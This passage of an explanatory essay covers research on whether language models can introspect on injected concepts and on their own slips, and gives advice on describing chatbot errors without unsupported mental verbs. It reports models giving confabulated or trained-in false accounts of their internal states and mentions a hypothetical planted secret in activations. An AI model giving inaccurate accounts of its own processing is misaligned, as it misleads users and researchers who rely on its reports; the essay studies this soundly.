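The timing also suggests that the models detected the injection first and found a name for it later. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones often came much later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at middle or late layers. Many of the correct answers therefore came from the injection continuing to push Qwen towards the word during its reply. The researchers compare this with psychologists Richard Nisbett and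 Timothy Wilson's well-known account of human introspection, in which people can notice that something has happened in their minds but make up the details afterwards.

Their controls also uncovered some strange errors. At one of the layers where the main result held up best, Qwen said in 29% of coherent trials that it detected a feeling of having hands. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported an injection into itself more often than either of these, so its reports seem to reflect more than a general tendency to say yes. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are weak evidence.

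*Latent Introspection* provides some evidence that information about the concept survives. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose from a numbered list of nine concepts, its later layers favoured the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", under the most favourable prompt. They never did so for "cats" or "bread". But Lederman and Mahowald point out that an injected pattern can keep affecting the output without the model recognising it, an objection that *Latent Introspection* accepts.

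If the same holds for slips, "that word was an accident" deserves somewhat more trust than "I was thinking of something else", because it requires only a signal that something did not fit. To say what it was thinking of, the model must identify the content of an earlier state, which is where the tested models most often guessed.

### Trained denials and the wording of the question

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected thoughts. They found features that normally push the model towards answering "No" when someone asks about an injected thought. Other features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the first group. A largely separate mechanism in later layers identifies the injected concept.

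They also tested whether some patterns succeed merely because they point towards "yes". If a single direction in the activations controlled the answer, adding the difference between two concepts and adding its opposite should not both lead to detection. Yet both did for 23.3% of the pairs of concepts that the model usually detected. A simple push towards "yes" may therefore contribute to detection, but it can't fully explain it.

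Gemma without post-training claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Models in another family first told the two cases apart reliably after developers trained them on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This training also appears to teach models to deny detecting injections. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its rate of false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model may therefore deny noticing anything because it was trained to, so its denial is also weak evidence.

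The wording of the question can have an equally large effect. The explanatory document that made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B much more likely to report injections had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. In *Latent Introspection*, Llama's accuracy fell from 75.2% without the document to 37.9% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The Qwen model's results were similar whether it was told, correctly, that researchers had changed its activations or, falsely, that they had changed its weights, so it apparently couldn't distinguish between the two kinds of change.

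*Latent Introspection* also cites a 2026 study by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in which models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from matched changes to the prompt. The models may detect only that something is unusual, not where it comes from. If so, when a user asks about a slip, an odd word in the transcript could trigger the same response as an odd internal state.

### Could uncertainty explain the results?

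The most sceptical explanation is that injections make a model less certain of all its answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post on tests of 14 open models, proposes that a model answers "yes" to the detection question because the injection has weakened its normal preference for "no". The injected pattern then pushes the model to name the concept, which the post calls "concept leakage".

An experiment that counts yes answers could easily miss a general effect that makes "yes" more likely on every question. Suppose a model is very sure that the Earth is not flat, scoring "yes" 10 points below "no", and less sure that it has received no injection, scoring "yes" only 3 points below. At temperature 1, an injection that raises "yes" by 3 points on both questions increases its probability from 0.005% to 0.09% on the Earth question and from 5% to 50% on the injection question. Someone counting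 answers would see many claims of detection and no sign of a general effect. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions has this weakness.

The post therefore compared the scores directly. Averaged over all the models, injections moved the detection question towards "yes" by almost exactly as much as they moved factual questions. But the difference varied widely between models, from 4.14 in favour of the detection question to 2.83 in favour of the factual ones. Opposite results could cancel out in the average, so it doesn't establish that none of the models can detect injections.

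In another test, researchers injected one concept into each model and asked about either that concept or an unrelated one. No model was significantly more likely to say yes when the two matched. *Introspection or entropy?* treats this as evidence against introspection, but Lederman and Mahowald's account also predicts it, since a model that detects only a disturbance could not identify which concept caused it.

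A third test used questions whose correct answer was "yes". If injections reduce certainty, they should push the model towards "no" on these questions. This happened in several models but not all. Across individual questions, the model's initial certainty predicted the shift fairly well. Reduced certainty could also explain why, in *Latent Introspection*, injections hardly affected answers to easy factual questions but changed answers to commonly misunderstood ones by up to 25.8 percentage points.

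In both the uncertainty account and the mechanism in Gemma, a disturbance weakens the model's default answer of "no". They differ on whether this happens specifically when the question is about the model's own state. The evidence seems mixed enough that a model's "yes, I noticed something" should carry little weight unless researchers have tested that model with suitable controls.

The "bread" experiment is harder to explain by uncertainty alone. Any pattern of similar strength should cause a general loss of certainty, but the effect on Opus 4.1 depended on the pattern matching the inserted word. Concept leakage doesn't explain the timing either. If a lingering pattern for "bread" merely made the word seem more acceptable, adding the pattern during the question should have worked at least as well as adding it earlier. Even the sceptical post says that models sometimes use earlier representations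 to decide whether an inserted word was theirs.

### How much weight the answer deserves

A chatbot's explanation of an ordinary error deserves about as much trust as an explanation from a knowledgeable stranger who has read the same transcript. It may well be right, but it counts as testimony only if it is more reliable than the stranger's. Lindsey favours a similar definition of introspection.

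A user can partly test whether a model's explanation of its own error draws on private information by giving the transcript to a different model and asking it to explain the error as if it had written the reply. If both models give the same explanation, the first didn't need private information to produce it. If the explanations differ, the first model may have had such information, or one of the explanations may be a bad guess.

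Asking "Did you mean to write that?" is better than asking "Why did you lie to me?", because the first question doesn't suggest a cause. The user can also ask the same question about a few words that nobody found odd. If the chatbot apologises for those too, it is responding to the question, and its apology for the odd word is weak evidence about whether it meant to write it.

A developer or researcher can measure how reliable a model is when it disowns a word by inserting words into some replies, leaving others alone, and counting how often the model disowns the inserted words and how often it disowns its own. Suppose, in a made-up example, that it disowns 90% of the inserted words and 60% of its own. If 10% of the words it is asked about were inserted, a word it disowns has only about a 14% chance of being one of them. If it disowned just 5% of its own words, that chance would be about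 67%. A model that did well on this test would still need to be tested on words that came from unlikely draws by the sampler.

The model's answer is weaker evidence than the token probabilities, the product's logs or an experiment on the activations that the answer supposedly describes.

Even if nobody can directly verify a chatbot's explanation for a slip, it may suggest a useful test. For example, if the explanation is that an irrelevant sentence earlier in the prompt caused the slip, the user can delete that sentence and run the prompt again.

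## Choosing words to describe what happened

Someone who has tested an odd passage still has to describe it to others. The phrases that come to mind, such as "slipped up" and "gave itself away", were meant for describing people, and each implies something about what happened inside the speaker.

### How people write about AI

Researchers who count descriptions of AI as human-like get very different figures, largely because they count different things. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for verbs such as "learns", "understands" and "knows" paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". Draisey (2026) reports in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* that these pairings were rarer than the researchers expected. In context, many did not treat the software as a person.

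Shardlow, Williams and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025). They report in their summary that 74% of research abstracts from a 2022 Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference and 88% of 49 news articles described AI in human terms at least once. The 74% is probably an error, because the counts in the paper give 64%.

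Annotators sorted each claim in these texts into one of three categories: not anthropomorphic ("We trained the model"), ambiguous ("The model learnt the class labels") or explicitly anthropomorphic ("The model understands"). The second example was ambiguous because an expert would read it as a metaphor but a newcomer might not. One ambiguous claim was enough for a whole article to count as anthropomorphic.

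Longer texts are more likely to count by this method. The share of claims that were anthropomorphic was similar in the abstracts (23%) and the news articles (24%), but an abstract contained about six claims and an article about 15. If every claim had a 23% chance of being anthropomorphic, a text with six claims would contain at least one about 79% of the time, and a text with 15 would do so about 98% of the time. The real figures are lower because such claims cluster in certain texts, but length alone could still produce most of the gap between abstracts and news. Length explains less well the difference in explicit claims, which made up 7.3% of claims in the news and 2.9% in the abstracts.

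In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) distinguished between describing language models as acting and describing them as thinking. They selected 1,631 articles mainly about language models from 18,032 articles about AI in 15 news outlets, then examined the sentences that had a language model as their grammatical subject. The model was described as doing something in 45.5% of the articles. Only 8.8% explicitly attributed a mental activity to it, and the researchers found no articles that attributed feelings to it. Some of the human-like descriptions were hostile, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters", so counting these descriptions does not measure enthusiasm for AI.

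| Texts | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ACL abstracts | At least one ambiguous or explicit claim | 64% of abstracts |
| News, 2023 | At least one ambiguous or explicit claim | 88% of articles |
| ACL abstracts | At least one explicit claim | 12.6% of abstracts |
| News, 2023 | At least one explicit claim | 46.9% of articles |
| News on language models, 2022–2024 | The model presented as an agent | 45.5% of articles |
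| News on language models, 2022–2024 | The model presented as an agent with a mental activity | 8.8% of articles |

Researchers also disagree about individual phrases. Mackiewicz says that "AI needs" only looks anthropomorphic. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) list "AI systems need more and more power every year" as an example of misleading language, because it leaves out the people who build and run the systems. Counting anthropomorphic phrases can't settle this disagreement, because the total depends on whether phrases like these are counted.

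Trained annotators who follow the same guidelines can recognise clear cases fairly easily, but they often disagree because many sentences about AI are unclear. In *AnthroSet*, Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) had linguists label sentences from AI research and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.39 and 0.22 in two sets of sentences. It rose to 0.92 and 0.60 when the researchers left out every sentence that at least one annotator had found inconclusive.

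Descriptions of chatbot slips often spread through screenshots on social media, where wording that describes AI as human-like appears to be more common. *Tracing the Humanisation of AI* (De Haan, 2025) compared 3.4 million tweets with 23,000 news articles and found markedly more of this wording on Twitter, including "know", "say" and "think" with ChatGPT as the subject. A search for such verbs would miss "gave itself away", which implies that the chatbot had something to hide.

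### Effects on readers

Critics of such wording often assume that it changes what readers believe about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language. For example, the human-like text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the plain text replaced with "the mechanisms behind them".

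The researchers compared how much opinions changed in the two groups on 13 measures, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of wording on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five and gave weak evidence of an effect on one.

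A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. To check this, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group articles warning of disasters caused by AI. That group's view of AI's impact on society became more negative, which shows that one reading session can shift opinions. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change.

However, this check doesn't extend to blame, because even the warnings produced no clear change in how participants ranked the responsibility of users, developers and AI systems. The survey may be poor at detecting changes in blame, which makes its null result on blame weaker than its null result on AI's impact on society.

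Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that wording had some effect on blame. They gave 122 students a story in which an AI called "Dr. AI" offered dangerous health advice and many patients ended up in hospital. In one version the AI was the grammatical agent, and in the other it was an instrument. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100.

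Average ratings did not differ between the versions. But the ratings were very unevenly spread, and in an analysis better suited to such data, students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the wording made it the agent, while students with more experience did not. Petersen and Almor conclude that people who know little about AI are more likely to adopt the picture of it that the wording suggests.

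Their results for the company do not fit this explanation well. Students blamed the company less when the AI was the agent, and this effect was stronger among the more experienced students, even though experience was supposed to protect against it. The sample was also small, and most students rated their experience as low.

Still, Petersen and Almor's study is closer to the problem of describing a slip, because they varied the description of the incident itself, as someone does when choosing between "the chatbot lied" and "the reply was false". Hou and colleagues varied the wording of background reading, then described the incidents to everyone in the same way.

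How researchers ask about blame can also affect the answer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study in which people who saw an AI as more human-like blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among those involved. When they rated each party separately, they did not blame the company less. A person may blame the AI more without excusing anyone else.

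Most of the evidence does not show that human-like wording increases trust in AI. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) found that human-like product descriptions did not raise trust overall, though they may influence some groups differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. If wording does affect these beliefs, "it worked out the answer" may encourage more reliance than "it panicked", even though the second phrase sounds more human.

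None of this shows that one badly worded post about a chatbot does much harm. Small effects could add up over years of reading, and a single session can't measure that. The argument for careful wording doesn't depend on such effects, because "The chatbot admitted that it had lied" is a false report if there was no lie, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion of AI.

### Whether to use mental verbs

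The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the classic argument against mental terms in 1976. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his complaint about programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". By choosing that name, they assumed what they had to prove. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". Bender and Inie quote his remedy, which was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding.

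"Realised" has the same problem when a writer uses it to describe "85, wait, 95", because it assumes the explanation the writer should be testing. A writer who uses "wrote" instead has to look for evidence elsewhere.

Bender and Inie would also stop using "mistake", "ignored" and "told". Saying that a system ignored something suggests that it could have paid attention, and saying that it told people something implies that it can communicate. They also object to wording that presents software as the one acting, because such wording hides the people responsible. Glessmer (2026) lists substitutions from a paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, such as "model errors" for "model mistakes" and "the students used ChatGPT" for "ChatGPT assisted students".

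The change from "mistakes" to "errors" suits apparent slips. In Reason's scheme, a mistake requires a wrong plan, whereas "85" is an error by the rules of arithmetic alone. Naming people also helps when they made a relevant choice. If a chatbot produced gibberish because its operator set the temperature to 2, "the operator set the temperature too high" is more informative than "the chatbot lost its mind". But nobody chose the word "85", so attributing it to a person would be as misleading as attributing a plan to the chatbot.

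Replacing a mental term with another metaphor may only swap one unsupported claim for another. "Hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, suggests that the model normally perceives the world and has temporarily stopped doing so. Freire and colleagues describe several proposed replacements. Mills and Angell prefer "mirage", which implies that the user experiences the illusion, while Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech produced without concern for its truth.

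"Bullshit" avoids suggesting faulty perception, but it doesn't help much in describing a particular error. If a model has no concern for truth, then "95" and "85" were equally bullshit, and the word can't be used to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Critics of a mental term therefore still have to describe what happened when the model made the error.

McDermott's argument also allows mental terms that pass a test. He wrote that a programmer who uses "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". The experiment with the journal's date proved that Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding, so the word "adding" is no longer wishful in that case.

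The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more permissive rule, which he called the intentional stance. Under this rule, we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals when that is the best way to predict and explain what it does. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, will usually do better by assuming it wants to protect its queen than by trying to follow its code. Petersen and Almor also cite a view that people can explain a machine's behaviour this way without believing it has a mind.

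The result of applying this rule depends on the apparent slip. "The chatbot believes it is human" predicts that it will include itself among humans whatever the topic, but models did this much less often for some topics and wordings than for others. "The chatbot follows the way people usually write about the topic" predicts this pattern much better, without assuming any belief. In the addition case, "the model is trying to give the right sum" does better, since it predicts that most repeated runs will end in 95.

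A false account of the mechanism can still produce correct predictions. Someone who assumed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer, 95, but would probably expect the wrong kinds of errors, because the researchers found no carrying step. The intentional stance is therefore a better guide to what a system will do next than to why it wrote one strange word. A writer who relies on it should say so, for instance by writing that the model "behaves as if" it were trying to give the right sum.

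Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, would apply mental terms to the character that the chatbot plays. A writer could then say that the assistant "thinks" or "regrets" something, much as they would about a character in a play, without claiming that the network does. This lets writers use ordinary language, and it suits cases where the wording belongs to a role. For example, a chatbot that says it steps outside when it gets anxious at parties is playing a person who does that.

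This view explains errors less well. If a novelist's typing error makes a character say that 36 and 59 are 85, the character hasn't slipped, because nothing in the story explains the number. Similarly, an unlucky draw by the sampler isn't something the assistant did within its role. The character's thoughts may explain why a reply is cheerful or apologetic, but not how a computation failed. Readers may also forget that "the assistant thought" describes a character, so the writer has to mention the role explicitly.

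People who avoid mental terms can make the opposite error and deny a capacity that the system has. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of doing so. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking an outside factor that stopped a competent model from performing well. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means refusing to count a capacity as real because the model doesn't exercise it the way people do.

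A reader who concluded from "85" that a model can't add might be committing auxiliary oversight, since the sampler could have drawn "85" although the model gave "95" a higher probability. A reader who said that Haiku doesn't really add, because it combines a rough estimate with the last digit, would be committing mechanistic chauvinism. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related error "anthropofabulation", which is judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. For example, it would be unfair to deny that a model corrected itself merely because it had to reread its own text, since human proofreaders do the same.

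These warnings could also be used to excuse every failure, because one can always imagine an outside factor that interfered. The remedy is to remove the suspected factor and check whether the model does better. If a model still miscounts the r's in "strawberry" when hyphens separate the letters, the claim that it can count but something interfered needs better evidence.

The positions conflict less over particular cases than they seem to. McDermott puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses a mental term, and Millière and Rathkopf ask that the standard of proof not require a human mechanism. A writer can accept both. Dennett requires less, since he accepts a term that predicts behaviour well even if nobody has examined the mechanism. That standard seems too low for a claim about what one odd word reveals.

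### Advice for writers

Published guidance generally favours cautious wording. In 2023 the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, advised journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them. In a 2024 document on the risks of generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used "confabulation" for false content that a system presents confidently, and treated "hallucination" as a colloquial term.

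In psychology, "confabulation" usually means a plausible but false account that a person gives of their past or their own behaviour, without intending to deceive. The word fits Claude's report that it carried the 1, but doesn't fit a wrong sum well. A writer who needs a more general word can use "false statement" or "error".

Mackiewicz considers strict lists of forbidden words flawed because the same word means different things in different contexts. She advises writers to consider who will read the text and how they might interpret it. To a machine-learning engineer, "the model learned the phrase" means that training changed the model's weights so that the phrase became more likely, but someone new to the subject might picture a pupil memorising it.

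The right wording also depends on the occasion. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* accepts that human-like descriptions may be harmless in everyday conversation but warns that they can blur responsibility in policy, where some legislation already describes tools as "making" consequential decisions. "It got confused" may be good enough when friends joke about a seahorse emoji, but it is too vague for an incident report, whose readers need to know whether to change the prompt, the temperature or the model.

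Freire and colleagues allow mental terms as shorthand if the writer makes their scope explicit and keeps the comparison with human behaviour separate from claims about the system's underlying capacities. A writer can do this by defining the term once, as in "by 'planned' we mean that the model represented the last word before it began the line". Quotation marks are a poor substitute because they express doubt without showing what the writer doubts. In "the chatbot 'realised' its mistake", the writer might doubt that there was an error, that the model detected it or that it was aware of anything.

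### From the output to a description

A good description begins with the output, which anyone with the transcript can check. It gives the exact words and, where possible, the model, the prompt and whether the wording recurred. "The model wrote" is usually safe. Shardlow and colleagues' annotation scheme classifies "writes" as explicitly anthropomorphic, but in this context the verb need only mean that the text came from the model. Even that can be false if a researcher supplied the first half of a sentence as a prefill, so the description should mention any prefill.

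The writer then gives any cause that someone has tested and says how they tested it. "Deleting the sentence about the bank balance brought the wrong height back below 1%" reports a test, whereas "the bank balance confused it" only suggests a cause. If the test used a different model, the writer names that model in the same sentence. If nobody has tested a cause, "the cause is unknown" is enough.

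The inference comes last, along with how confident the writer is and why. That confidence should depend on how directly the evidence bears on the particular reply. Token probabilities recorded during the reply can support a firm statement about the sampler. Fifty repeated runs can support a firm statement about how often the wording occurs, but a weaker one about why it occurred in that reply. An experiment on another company's model usually supports only a claim worded with "may".

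Before using a mental verb, the writer should list what would have to be true for it to apply. "It realised its mistake" implies that the first answer was wrong, that the model registered this, and that registering it led to the new answer. A calculator can confirm that the first answer was wrong. The other two claims need experiments, because the word "wait" is not enough to establish either. Even if experiments supported both, "detected the error" would be safer than "realised", which many readers will take to mean conscious awareness.

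The same exercise works for other common phrases.

| Phrase | What it implies | Evidence it needs | Plainer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It slipped up" | The system was set to produce something else | A higher score for another answer, a representation of another answer, or a developer's aim that the reply departed from, with the standard named | "The reply gave 85, but the sum is 95" |
| "It gave itself away" | The model held some hidden content, and that content caused the wording | The content was present before the word, changing it changes the word, and an unrelated change of similar size does not | "The reply used 'we' to refer to humans" |
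| "It was calculating" | The model was still working out the answer, or had an intermediate result | An intermediate result in the activations, and a different answer when researchers replace it | "The reply gave one answer and then another" |
| "It realised its mistake" | The model detected the error, and this led to the correction | A better second answer, and tests showing that detection of the error caused the change | "The reply replaced 85 with 95, which is correct" |
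| "It admitted it" | The statement is true, and the model had some basis for it beyond the user's complaint | Similar statements when they are true but not when they are false, including for words nobody complained about | "When the user objected, the model wrote that it had made an error" |
| "It meant to say 95" | The model had 95 as its intended answer before it wrote 85 | Scores or activations from just before "85", and a stated definition of "intended" | "95 had the higher score, but the sampler drew 85", if someone has the scores |

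"The reply used 'we' to refer to humans" is a much weaker claim than "it gave itself away", and the only reason to prefer it is that the stronger claim lacks evidence. If researchers found a planted secret in the model's activations and showed that it caused a particular word, they could write "the secret caused the word", which would be plain, accurate and just as strong as "it gave itself away".

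### Three descriptions rewritten

Suppose someone posts, "The chatbot gave itself away by writing 'we humans'." After some tests, whose results are invented here, the description could be:

When asked "How much sleep do we need?", the chatbot wrote "we humans need about eight hours a night". In 50 new conversations, 41 replies included the chatbot among humans, compared with 24 of 50 when the question didn't mention anyone. The question's wording affects how often this happens and probably contributed here. These tests don't show whether the model represents itself as human.

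The rewrite is longer, but unlike the post, it explains how to make the phrase less common. It also leaves open the question of what the model represents. A developer who found "we humans" inappropriate could act on the rewrite without settling that question.

"It was calculating mid-sentence and realised its mistake" combines two untested claims about the sum. With the probabilities from the example at temperature 1, a better version would be:

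> The reply gave 36 + 59 as 85 and then corrected the answer to 95. Just before the first answer, the model gave "95" a probability of 84% and "85" a probability of 11%, but the sampler drew "85". Nobody has tested whether the model added the numbers again before it wrote "95".

Here the writer could also say "the system slipped", after explaining that the word means a departure from the model's most likely answer. Without the probabilities, the writer could keep only the first sentence and would then need to say that the cause of the wrong answer is unknown. The writer could not use "slipped", because "85" might have been the model's most likely answer.

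The seahorse replies tempt people to write something like "ChatGPT knew that the emoji was wrong and desperately kept looking". A more accurate description has to keep the findings on two models apart:

A user asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, for a seahorse emoji, which Unicode doesn't include. ChatGPT wrote that it would print one, but it printed a dragon, retracted it and printed a shrimp. In a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, Theia Vogel found signs of "sea", "horse" and an emoji in the activations at the point where the emoji should have appeared. ChatGPT may have failed for the same reason, that it represented an emoji it couldn't print, but outsiders can't check GPT-5's activations.

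An accurate description would leave out "desperately" because no evidence supports it. "Knew" is more debatable. The retraction suggests that the model could tell a dragon from a seahorse once the dragon was in the text, but not that it knew the dragon was wrong while writing it. "The model retracted the dragon" describes only what is visible in the text.

Caution can also remove information that researchers worked hard to obtain. In the rhyming experiments, a very careful writer might report only this:

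> The system produced a second line that rhymed with the first.

This is all true, but it would also be true if the model had improvised until the last word and then happened to find a rhyme. The researchers had ruled that out for this couplet. A better sentence is "Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rhyme, in the sense that it represented 'rabbit' before starting the line and chose earlier words to fit it."

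Even in that sentence, "chose" could suggest that the model compared several wordings, which the experiment didn't test, so "and this affected the earlier words" would be better. "Planned" can stay, because the experiment tested both parts of the definition that follows it.
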